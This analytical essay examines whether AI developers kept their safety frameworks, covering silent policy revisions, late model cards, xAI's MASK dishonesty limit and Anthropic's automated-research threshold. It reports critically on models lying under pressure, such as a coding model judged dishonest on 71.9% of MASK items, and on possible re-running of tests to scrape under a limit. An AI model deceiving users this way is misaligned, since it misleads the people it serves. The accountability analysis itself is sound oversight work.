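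Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to "record the differences from the prior draft in the Change Log". The log's entry for version 3.0 has two sentences, one that describes the update as "a comprehensive rewrite" and one that links to a blog post. Even if the post counts as part of the log, it leaves out some of the differences, including the end of a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. This possible breach is minor, but it is one of the few that anyone can check without inside information.

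Anthropic did disclose the most important change. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to pause training if a model became capable enough to need stronger security, and to wait until that security was in place. Version 3.0 requires a delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic must then delay until it matches them. The policy does not require a delay if competitors are close behind and cannot make that case.

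News reports that Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026 are accurate, but the pledge was by then weaker than the original. In 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its safety measures fell behind its models. Under the October 2024 version of its framework, it could instead use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. In the changelog for that version, Anthropic wrote that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Zhu codes the change as a silent weakening.

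Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite:

- **Competition:** If careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.
- **Unclear thresholds:** Tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act.
- **Politics:** Governments had moved towards competitiveness and growth, and away from safety rules.
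- **Feasibility:** One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

Anthropic added that it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safety levels so they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

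Holden Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change for about a year, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he concedes that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself. He thinks such commitments had distorted the company's planning, and that goals it could realistically reach would reduce risk more.

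Critics answer that Anthropic's staff had encouraged that impression. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled employees saying that the policy was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it. The commenter exempted Karnofsky from this criticism, but another disagreed, citing a 2024 report in which Karnofsky had advocated "if-then" commitments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the episode as a question of trust and notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the original promises.

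These arguments concern different promises. The written policy allowed for revision, so Anthropic did not break it by replacing the pause rule, provided that it followed the amendment procedure. Employees may have promised more in conversation than the policy did. If so, the critics have a legitimate complaint about Anthropic's honesty or reliability, but not about its adherence to its framework.

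A developer can also weaken a commitment without weakening its practice. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that Anthropic dropped the pause commitment without lowering any of its existing protections. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. But outsiders cannot call it a breach if a company ends a voluntary pause early. Under the old rule, they could have called it a breach if Anthropic had resumed training without the required security.

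### A separate document for California

For Anthropic, an observer also has to decide whether a duty comes from the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy or from the Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company published on December 19, 2025 to comply with SB 53. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described the compliance framework as the first such plan from a major AI company.

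Commitments can move between the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Frontier Compliance Framework. Version 2.2 of the policy promised plans for security audits, which Anthropic expected to include tests by renowned experts and independent checks of its risk assessments. Version 3.0 omits that passage. The nearest equivalent is in the Frontier Compliance Framework, which states that Anthropic regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. Zhu found nothing in Anthropic's account of the revision that connected the two passages. Someone who read only version 3.0 would think the audits had gone, without seeing the vaguer promise that replaced them.

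The Frontier Compliance Framework has had four versions, and Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from its website by the time Zhu collected the documents. The changelog still describes them, but not in enough detail to reconstruct the text. In the March 2026 entry, for example, Anthropic wrote that it had revised its risk tiers "to better align with our evolving threat models", without saying whether they became stricter. The state can demand the text from Anthropic, but anyone else who wants to know what SB 53 required of the company between January and late July 2026 needs a copy that somebody saved at the time.

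The same check helps with the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI has its own companion document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which Zhu dates to May 28, 2026. That is almost four months after the model's release, so this document cannot be the framework OpenAI had to follow under SB 53 in February. Unless OpenAI had published another document for that purpose, the date strengthens the case that the Preparedness Framework applied.

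### xAI's revisions without explanations

xAI has revised its framework four times, and Zhu found no changelog, announcement or other account of any of the revisions. Two were substantial. The August 2025 version made 34 material changes, including the replacement of a commitment to have outside experts attack xAI's safeguards. The June 2026 version made 44, of which 24 weakened or removed a commitment. One of these replaced the numerical limit on dishonesty with general wording about acceptable risk.

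Zhu cannot calculate a silent revision rate for xAI because xAI published no account of its revision to compare the changes with. Ranking companies by this rate can therefore mislead. Anthropic's 67% for version 3.0 looks bad next to xAI's blank entry, even though Anthropic published thousands of words about its revision. The old and new versions of xAI's framework are both public, so outsiders can still compare them and establish what xAI had committed to on a given date, but they have no statement of why it changed the rules.

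The apparent lack of a published explanation for the June 2026 revision may itself breach SB 53. The statute was in force by then, and a revision with 44 material changes seems to have required a published justification within thirty days. However, SB 53 does not define a material modification, and xAI may have published an explanation that Zhu did not find. A breach of the statute would not show whether xAI followed the framework's own rules on testing and release.

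### Changing a rule before it applies

A developer that changes a rule before acting has not broken the old rule, unless something the old rule required was already due. It may still have broken its procedure for making changes. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a revision, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to hold the company accountable. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. Outsiders can check the publication date but must rely on the company's word that it followed the other steps.

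A dispute from May 2025 shows how people can mistake a revision for a breach. Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and in 2023 it promised to define level 4 (ASL-4) by the time it reached level 3 (ASL-3). When it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not kept this promise. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. In the changelog for version 2.1, dated March 31, 2025, Anthropic stated that it had decided not to maintain the commitment. The release came more than seven weeks later, so it did not break the policy in force at the time.

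Obsolete was right that the change was easy to miss. The summary on Anthropic's web page described a new commitment to reconsider its thresholds but did not mention the commitment this replaced. After publication, Obsolete amended its article to note that a redline linked from the same page discussed the removal. Reading the redline first would have led to a better-supported story, that Anthropic had withdrawn a promise with little publicity rather than apparently broken it.

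Anthropic made a second change on May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, when it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The old version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers Anthropic had to guard against. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders, including employees with access to systems that process model weights, and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic has not disclosed how many employees the new exclusion covers.

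Anthropic published a redline of this revision and gave its reasons in the changelog. It argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting past a model's refusals, and that theft of the model's weights by a few employees added little to it. For models that could automate AI research, it was more worried about sabotage by the model than about theft. Anthropic called the revision "minor". Critics replied that employees might be a large part of the security problem, and that as models became more valuable, thieves would have other reasons to steal the weights.

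The timing is evidence of a problem, though not proof, because a company that found it could not meet its old standard would have a strong motive to change it just before release. But companies that could meet the standard might also change it then, since staff preparing for a launch have to read the rules closely and may find a requirement they think pointless or too burdensome to maintain. A late change is more likely from a company that could not meet its standard, but nobody has measured how often compliant developers make one, so it is unknown how much more likely.

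The release has to be judged by the new text, which was in force on May 22. It is unclear whether the old standard had already applied to the model inside the company. Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 security once the company could no longer rule out that a model needed it, and this could have happened before May 14. Anthropic wrote in its report on the safeguards that, after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had decided to apply stronger protections to its next top model even if it had not yet found them necessary. That precautionary decision would not by itself have triggered the ASL-3 requirement.

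To show a breach, a critic would need to know when Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, and have evidence that its security at that time fell short of the old standard. Temporary restrictions on access to the weights could have kept the company in compliance until the rule changed. Without those internal records, outsiders can conclude that Anthropic openly weakened a requirement shortly before releasing the first model to which it applied the ASL-3 standard, but they cannot tell whether it had been meeting the earlier version.

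## Comparing release dates with publication dates

Many duties in safety frameworks and public pledges fall due at a particular moment, usually when a developer releases a model. Once an observer knows which text applied, they can put the developer's actions in order on a timeline of six dates and check whether each came in time.

| Date | Where outsiders can find it | Common problem |
|---|---|---|
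| First internal use | Remarks by staff or in system cards | Developers seldom publish it |
| Preview | Announcements, developer documentation | Private previews may leave no public trace |
| General release | Announcements, developer documentation | Some models stay in preview for months |
| First system card | Archived copies, press reports | The listed date may be that of the latest edit |
| Later edits to the card | Comparison of archived copies | The archive can miss edits between captures |
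| Framework revision | Version dates, archived copies | A developer may replace a file without renumbering it |

Outsiders can usually establish the day of a public release, but it may differ by country and product. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found that developers delayed or withheld 11% of their releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the United States. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus became available on the web app in the EU 71 days later than in the United States, although software developers in the EU could use it as soon as Americans could. A timeline should therefore record where a model came out and through which product.

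A system card's date needs more care. Google DeepMind's index page, *Model cards*, gives one "published or updated" date for each card. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that date is June 27, 2025, more than two months after the first card appeared. If the listed date matches the release date, the card was public on time. If the listed date is later, only an archived copy or a press report from the time can show when the card first appeared.

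The date of first internal use is the hardest of the six to establish. The date the safety tests finished also matters because a framework may require testing before release, but system cards do not always give this date.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, with an "experimental" label and no information about safety tests. On April 2, a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a model card was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had not published a card because the release was experimental. She said Google would publish one at the production launch, describing tests it had already run.

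PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by a campaign group, links to archived copies of the model card. On April 16, 22 days after the release, Google made essentially the same model available as a "preview" and published the first card, which had only a brief section on safety tests. On April 28, Google replaced it with a 17-page version that gave results from specific evaluations and mentioned "third party external testers". A longer report followed in late June. That fits a plan quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), under which Google would publish one detailed technical report per model family, after general release.

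On August 29, 60 UK parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it had signed at the Seoul summit. Their open letter asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. It also asked for a fixed timetable for safety reports and the names of outside testers. Google replied to TIME that it was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those made in Seoul, and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone rigorous safety checks. (Both articles date the summit to February 2024. It took place in May, which is a reason to take dates from original documents.)

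Google's best defence is that the Seoul pledge set no deadline. Google promised to "publicly report" its models' capabilities and limitations, and it did so, although late. PauseAI accuses Google of less than the headlines suggest. It argues that the late model card broke "the spirit" of a commitment to assess risks before deployment, and it claims an explicit violation only over Google's silence about whether governments had tested the model.

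The delay is harder to reconcile with a pledge Google made at the White House in 2023. Google promised reports for "all new significant model public releases" more powerful than the industry's best at the time. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, argued that Google's own marketing put Gemini 2.5 Pro within that scope. The passage Transformer quotes has no exception for experimental releases. It also has no deadline, though a report on a public release would most naturally come out at the same time as the model. The delay therefore defeated much of the pledge's purpose, but it did not clearly break the pledge's terms.

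Both pledges are separate from Google's safety framework, which was then in version 2.0. Even a clear breach of either pledge would not show that Google had failed to follow the framework.

### What a late card implies about testing

If a developer was required to publish a model card by a deadline, a late card shows that it missed the deadline. The delay is much weaker evidence that the developer skipped its tests. According to Doshi, Google did not publish cards with experimental releases, so its card would have been late whether or not the tests were complete, and the delay is almost no evidence that Google skipped them. The same delay would be stronger evidence of skipped tests at a company that normally publishes cards on release day.

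OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, also came out without a card in February 2025. OpenAI said it had done "rigorous safety testing" and published the card 22 days after the release. Transformer's editor had asked about the tests before the card came out and received some information. Asking early is useful because it produces a dated statement that anyone can compare with the later card.

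Transformer points out that without a card, outsiders cannot tell whether a company did any safety evaluations. A late card can show that the evaluations took place, but unless it includes their dates, readers cannot tell whether they came before the release.

Google told TIME that it gave Gemini 2.5 Pro to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, only after the March 25 release. The institute's results therefore could not have influenced the decision to release the model. The disclosure is better evidence about the order of events than the late card, but it does not establish a breach, because the Seoul text asks companies to consider external evaluations "as appropriate" and Google also named three private testers without saying when they had access.

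### Labels that move the starting date

Under Doshi's explanation, the card's due date depended on what Google called the release. It can be reasonable to release an unfinished model to a few users and collect their feedback before writing full documentation, but days before Doshi spoke, Google had given the model to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. Who can use a model is a better guide to whether a developer has deployed it than what the developer calls the release.

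A model may also stay labeled experimental permanently. A footnote on Google's index page describes Gemini 2.0 Pro as "released as an experimental model only", and the page lists no card for it. If a duty starts at the production launch, a developer can avoid that duty by never declaring a production launch.

A model can also keep its "preview" label for months. Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro in preview in February 2026, and in August the model's identifier in Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* documentation still ended in "preview". Google published the model card on launch day, so the label caused no delay. But if the duty to publish had depended on general release, it might not have begun until months later.

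OpenAI used a different kind of exemption for GPT-4.1 in 2025. It announced that it would not publish a safety report because the model was "not a frontier model", meaning it was not among the most capable. OpenAI pointed out that its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks.

Whether such an exemption holds depends on how the relevant document defines its scope. OpenAI had a reasonable argument under the White House pledge, which covered only models more powerful than the industry's best. The argument would not work under California's SB 53, because the law covers a model that passes its computing threshold even if the same company sells a better one.

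Frameworks can cover fewer models than the California statute does. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) defines a frontier model as one whose general capabilities "near or exceed those of other Google models". A model well behind Google's best could therefore fall outside most of the framework and still need a public report in California.

Version 3.1 also partly provides the definition of deployment that the lawmakers wanted. It defines external deployment as release to anyone outside Google, and requires an assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment. Google may waive the assessment for low-risk releases, such as giving a model to a few trusted testers. A public release counts as external deployment even if Google calls it experimental. The framework still sets no deadline for publishing the assessment results.

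### Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026

Deep Think is a mode in which Gemini uses more computing power on each answer. Calling it a "mode" raises a similar problem, because if a mode is only a way of running an existing model, the developer may argue that that model's evaluations cover it.

Google had treated earlier versions of Deep Think more cautiously. The Gemini 2.5 version had its own model card, dated August 1, 2025. When Google announced the first Gemini 3 version that November, it gave safety testers access before subscribers, according to Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*.

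On February 12, 2026, Google released a major update to Gemini 3 Deep Think for AI Ultra subscribers and selected researchers, engineers and companies. The accompanying document, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), explains how Google ran the capability benchmarks but contains no safety results.

The jump on ARC-AGI-2 from 31.1% to 84.6% exaggerates the effect of the update, because the lower score comes from the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reports that the previous Deep Think had scored 45.1%, at about 100 times the cost of the ordinary model. But even the rise from 45.1% to 84.6% is hard to call immaterial.

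Google's spokesperson at first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and was covered by that model's evaluations. According to Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google's corrected position was that it did not think the update triggered its framework's requirements, but it had run extra tests anyway and would share them soon.

On February 19, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a full evaluation under the company's framework, "focusing on Deep Think mode". The evaluation found that the model had reached none of the framework's capability thresholds, which Google calls critical capability levels.

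The release dates, the scores and the card are documented, but Google's replies are known mainly through the people who received or discussed them. Gallagher reports The Midas Project's claim that the updated Deep Think already ran on the new model, but that claim began as an inference.

Google's pages now strongly support that inference. The launch announcement, Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, describes the new model as the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the previous week's Deep Think results. A later product page, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, labels the 84.6% score "Gemini 3.1 Deep Think Feb 2026". The spokesperson's first answer may have been imprecise rather than wholly false, because the card describes Gemini 3.1 Pro as "based on Gemini 3 Pro". But being based on the earlier model would not by itself justify relying on the old evaluations.

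Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), then in force, called for a further risk assessment after a material improvement. But it did not require Google to repeat steps "where a previous risk assessment is still appropriate", which resembles the spokesperson's first answer. Relying on the earlier assessment would be difficult to defend after such a large improvement, unless Google had tested whether its conclusions still held.

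The framework required an assessment, not a public report, so the seven-day gap does not show that Google broke this rule. Compliance depends on whether Google finished the assessment before February 12. The card gives its results "as of February, 2026" and does not date the tests. The evaluation covered five kinds of risk and was published a week after the update, so it had probably begun before the update. This gives some support to Google's claim about additional tests, but the tests may not have been complete at launch.

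Before the link to Gemini 3.1 Pro was clear, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown argued that the critics were missing the real problem, which was that anyone willing to spend enough on computing could already get more out of existing models than Deep Think offered. He said developers should test every model with such spending in mind. Mowshowitz replied that if outsiders could match Google's method, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with it at the original launch, and if they could not, the new method needed its own tests. Either way, calling Deep Think a mode does not remove the need for an evaluation that covers it.

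### The deadline in California and punctuality in 2026

SB 53 sets a deadline, which the Seoul pledge did not. The required summary, which the law calls a transparency report, is due before or when the model is deployed, as the National Law Review and Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) explain. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had been released under this law and met its definition of a frontier model, a 22-day delay in publishing the report would have been a violation even if Google had completed every test.

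The Deep Think update came out six weeks after the law took effect. If it gave subscribers Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that model was new or substantially modified, the report was due on February 12 and Google published it a week late. This accusation is stronger than the one about Google's framework because it does not depend on private testing dates. An accuser would still have to show that the model passed the law's computing threshold, and the model card gives no figure for the computing used. Google could also argue that the modification was not substantial under its own criteria.

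Google changed those criteria two months later. Under version 3.0, Google had to reassess a model after a material rise in performance, because such a rise might undermine the reasons for accepting the model's risks. Under version 3.1, it must do so only if it also believes the rise could have that effect. Google uses both conditions to decide whether it has made a "substantial modification", the kind of change that triggers a report under SB 53. In the changelog, Google mentions "more detail on our risk management process" but not the added condition. A large jump on a benchmark would therefore be weaker evidence of a missed duty today than it was in February.

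The dates of some prominent releases suggest that punctuality has improved:

| Release | Date | First card |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | February 2025 | 22 days later |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | 22 days later |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 2025 | None planned; OpenAI claimed an exemption |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | August 2025 | Same day |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | Same day |
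| OpenAI GPT-5.3-Codex | February 5, 2026 | Same day |
| Google Deep Think update | February 12, 2026 | 7 days later, in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 19, 2026 | Same day |

These cases are too few, and too concentrated on two companies, to establish a trend across the industry. The late cards from 2025 are well known because people complained about them, so they may make that year look worse than it was. SB 53 cannot be the only cause of any improvement, because OpenAI and Google were publishing some cards on release day before it took effect.

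For later models, Google's index lists the dates of the latest updates, which are May 19, 2026 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and October 13 for Gemini 4 Argon. An observer would have to compare these with the release dates and look for archived copies if they differ.

A model card published on time can still contain very little information. Mowshowitz was glad that Google had run its framework's tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but called it "rather unacceptable" that the company published only brief summaries of the results.

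## Reading a system card as a record of compliance

A system card helps outsiders judge whether a developer followed its safety framework only if it addresses the duties in that framework. Developers also write cards for customers and researchers, so the material on one duty may be scattered across several sections, and outsiders have to match it to the duty themselves.

The work begins with a list of duties from the version in force, each split into its parts. For each part, the observer copies out the passage of the card that answers it and grades the evidence:

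| Grade | What the card contains | What readers take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing on the duty | Everything |
| Asserted | A statement that the developer did the work or met the standard | That the statement is true |
| Described | An account of how the developer did it, without results | That it worked |
| Measured | A result that readers can compare with the rule | That the developer ran the test properly and reported it fully |
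| Checked by an outsider | A result that a named outsider produced or reviewed | That the outsider had enough access and independence |

The grade applies to the evidence and is separate from the verdict on whether the developer followed its framework, since a measured result can show a breach and an unsupported claim can be true. One duty may need several grades, because a developer can measure a model's abilities but only assert that its safeguards are good enough.

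A mention of outside evaluators does not earn the top grade by itself. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the company gave outside evaluators an early version of the model so they could test its refusals and look for deception. xAI did not name the evaluators or publish their findings, so the passage is an assertion.

The best checklist for a system card is the set of disclosure promises in the developer's own framework, because they cover what the developer must publish. OpenAI promises to publish capability evaluations for each category it tracks. If a card left one out, OpenAI would have broken that promise even if it had run the tests. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) lists benchmark results and reviews of the company's own adherence only as things it "may publish", so an observer can point out that they are missing but cannot call that a breach.

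Language models can do part of this reading. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used three of them to grade public documentation on 23 subjects as absent, mentioned or detailed. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic each reached about 80% of the possible score. But the score measures only how complete the documentation is. A developer gets credit for reporting a result in detail even if the result breaks the developer's own rule, and xAI published a result that apparently broke its own rule.

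### xAI's honesty limit

xAI's framework of August 20, 2025 set two numerical conditions for deployment. One was the 50% limit on MASK. The other required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test.

MASK compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester asks again without the role. xAI counted an answer as dishonest if the model had a consistent belief and explicitly contradicted it. Evasive answers did not count as dishonest, so a model with a 49% dishonesty rate was not necessarily honest the other 51% of the time.

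The coding model's score of 71.9% comes from xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card*, dated August 26, 2025. The score is unusually good evidence because xAI tested the final version of the model and had no obvious reason to exaggerate a bad result.

xAI argued in the card that the result did "not currently pose serious concerns", because it did not expect many people to use a coding model as a general assistant. It also judged the overall risk to be low because the model was weaker than Grok 4 at dangerous tasks. Both are arguments that the release was safe, which is a different question from whether the model met the condition for release. xAI also weakened its own case by noting elsewhere in the card that people could use the model for general chat. It gave that as the reason for running most of the tests it had run on Grok 4.

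The sentence that sets the limit has no exception for coding models, and the card never mentions the limit at all.

xAI's better defence is in the framework's last section. There the company wrote that for "a particular modality and/or type of release", the expected benefits might outweigh the risks that a benchmark had identified. Its example was a model with dangerous hacking skills that it might release to trusted parties to help defenders. A coding model sold mainly to businesses and through partners might count as such a type of release. But the clause involves weighing benefits against risks, and xAI did not do that in the card. It argued instead that the risk was small.

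The public record is therefore fairly strong evidence that xAI breached its framework. Six days after the date on the framework, xAI released a model that failed the framework's condition, and in the card it did not invoke the clause that might have excused the release. Some doubt remains because xAI might have applied the clause in private, and because it described its thresholds in the framework's introduction as ones it "may utilize".

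A reader can easily match a duty to the wrong passage, as the limit of 1 in 20 shows. xAI reported that the coding model answered 0% of harmful requests on its refusal test. That test covers serious crimes in general, from child exploitation to cyberattacks, but the framework's limit applies to a separate set of biology and chemistry questions. The card gives no result for that set, so the correct grade is "absent." A hostile reader could also wrongly count the model's 17% answer rate on AgentHarm, a test of malicious tasks that require tools, as a breach, but the limit does not cover that test either.

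### A score just under the limit

In November 2025, xAI released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49% on MASK and so met the condition. A result this close to the limit may make readers suspect that the company tuned the model or repeated the test until it passed.

Chance alone could put a model on either side of the line. xAI's framework did not specify the number of questions or runs. On a test with 1,000 questions, the standard error of a 49% score is:

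√(0.49 × 0.51 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points

A model with a true rate of 51% could easily score 49%. Repeated testing makes such a result more likely if the developer reports only the lowest score. A model with a true rate of 52% would have about a 10% chance of scoring below 50% on one run, but about a 42% chance of doing so at least once in five runs with fresh questions each time.

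But a single narrow pass is weak evidence that a developer did this. Grok 4 had scored 43%, so a successor that behaved similarly would probably score in the forties anyway. Scores just under the limit across many releases would be harder to explain innocently.

The next score xAI reported was much lower, at 27% for Grok 4.20 in April 2026, when the numerical limit still applied. xAI used "a modified version" of MASK without describing the changes, so readers have to assume that they did not make the test easier. The card lists Grok 4's 43% beside the new score, but the comparison is fair only if xAI retested Grok 4 on the modified version. The 27% also covers only the mode in which one copy of the model works alone. xAI gave no score for the mode in which several copies work together, saying that MASK's prompts interfered with the instructions each copy receives. That explanation is reasonable,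 but one form of the deployed system still has no result to compare with the limit.

Outsiders can't run the same check on newer models, because xAI replaced the number with general wording in June 2026.

### What supports a "below threshold" claim

Most capability thresholds describe an ability in words, so a developer has to use test scores to argue that its model has or lacks that ability. The strength of that argument depends on four pieces of information.

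The most useful detail a system card can give is the score that would have counted as crossing the threshold. OpenAI had pass marks for its cybersecurity tests of GPT-5.3-Codex and treated the model as High capability after the model passed all three. Without a pass mark, readers cannot tell whether a result is reassuring. For Grok 4.20, xAI argued that the model did not exceed "the current frontier" on a hacking test and so did not substantially increase the risk. By that standard, a dangerous model would pass if a rival had already released an equally dangerous one.

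Human baselines help readers interpret a model's score. Grok Code Fast 1 scored 28.7% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, and human experts scored 22.1%. On a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the model scored 19.9% and experts 38.4%. xAI concluded that the model did not "meaningfully change the risk landscape", but it based this mainly on Grok 4 being stronger and made little use of the baselines.

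Checking a developer's prose against its tables can also reveal errors. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI wrote that the model did worse than people on CloningScenarios, a set of multi-step genetics problems, but its table shows the model scoring 67% and people 60%. The error may be innocent, but it makes the model look less capable than its score indicates.

Elicitation matters most when a score is low, because the model may have failed only in that set-up. For its tests of dangerous abilities, xAI sensibly removed Grok Code Fast 1's safeguards and gave the model tools, which it expected to improve the results. But it used what it called a "simple" set-up for the hacking test, so the result doesn't show how much a determined attacker could improve the model's performance. A card supports a stronger conclusion if it reports how many attempts the model had, its computing budget, and whether further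 effort was still raising its score.

Finally, the developer should have tested the version it released. xAI ran its honesty and refusal tests for Grok Code Fast 1 on the final version, but tested dangerous abilities on a "near-release" one. That probably made little difference, since late training is more likely to change how readily a model refuses than its ability to answer virology questions. Testing an earlier version could matter more for Grok 4.20, because the outside evaluators who tested its refusals had only an early version.

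### Claude Fable 5.2 and three duties

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Tests of the model's abilities therefore apply to both products, but tests of safeguards apply only to the product tested.

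The version of the Responsible Scaling Policy to check is 3.4, which took effect on July 8. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) still described it as the latest version three days before the release.

Under version 3 of the policy, Anthropic makes its overall case for safety in risk reports. *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an unofficial summary of version 3.0, says that if a new model is "significantly more capable" than those in the last risk report, Anthropic must also publish a discussion of how the model changes that report's analysis. The 5.2 card is therefore best read alongside the August 2026 risk report.

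Three duties show how much the evidence can vary within one release:

| Duty | Evidence | What rests on Anthropic's word |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Measured | That the results fall below the threshold |
| Maintain protections against known weapons | Described | That the protections are as strong as the policy requires |
| Apply the threshold for automated AI research | Checked by an outsider, in part | That the company had not crossed the threshold at release |

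Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns novel weapons. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists, and so carry a new weapon from design to use. Anthropic judged that the 5.2 model had not crossed it.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main evidence from the card. Expert teams used Mythos 5.2 on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Graders gave none of their reports more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the model's work, such as overestimating how new its ideas were. These findings support the company's conclusion.

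Other results suggest the opposite. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their submissions without the model, compared with an estimate of 8.4 days for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. The teams also reported "significant operational issues" with products and tools, so the trial may have understated what the model can do with fewer such problems.

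Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. Readers need that number to tell how wide a margin 3 out of 10 leaves. In its June card for Mythos 5, Anthropic had already called its CB-2 judgement "much less clear" than for previous models. The tests are good evidence that Anthropic did the assessment, but weaker evidence that its conclusion was right.

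**Known weapons.** In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic commits to "maintain or improve on" the protections it adopted for earlier models. These include classifiers (separate models that screen for dangerous requests) at least as robust as its first ones. The policy allows exemptions for trusted users, so giving vetted biologists access to Mythos does not by itself violate it. Anthropic has described who gets which product, which earns a grade of "described."

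Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed a goal of matching or exceeding the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for getting past its safeguards. The company compared an automated attack system with bounties that ran from April 20 to September 11, 2026. This is some evidence of how well Anthropic tests these classifiers, but it doesn't show how many weaknesses they have, and the bounties ended two months before Fable 5.2 came out. To grade this duty as measured, a reader would need results for the first classifiers and the current ones under the same attacks.

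Anthropic counts its automated research threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling means making two years of progress in one. If a usual year's progress were equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing, a year at the doubled pace would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

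Anthropic decided that the 5.2 release did not trigger this threshold, and Mowshowitz strongly objects. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on that assessment, also concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed it by July 15, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

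Anthropic could answer by pointing to the policy's warning that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. An estimate of how much faster the research goes may therefore not measure what the threshold describes. Even if it does, 1.9 is so close to 2 that the uncertainty in the estimate matters more than whether it is above or below 2.

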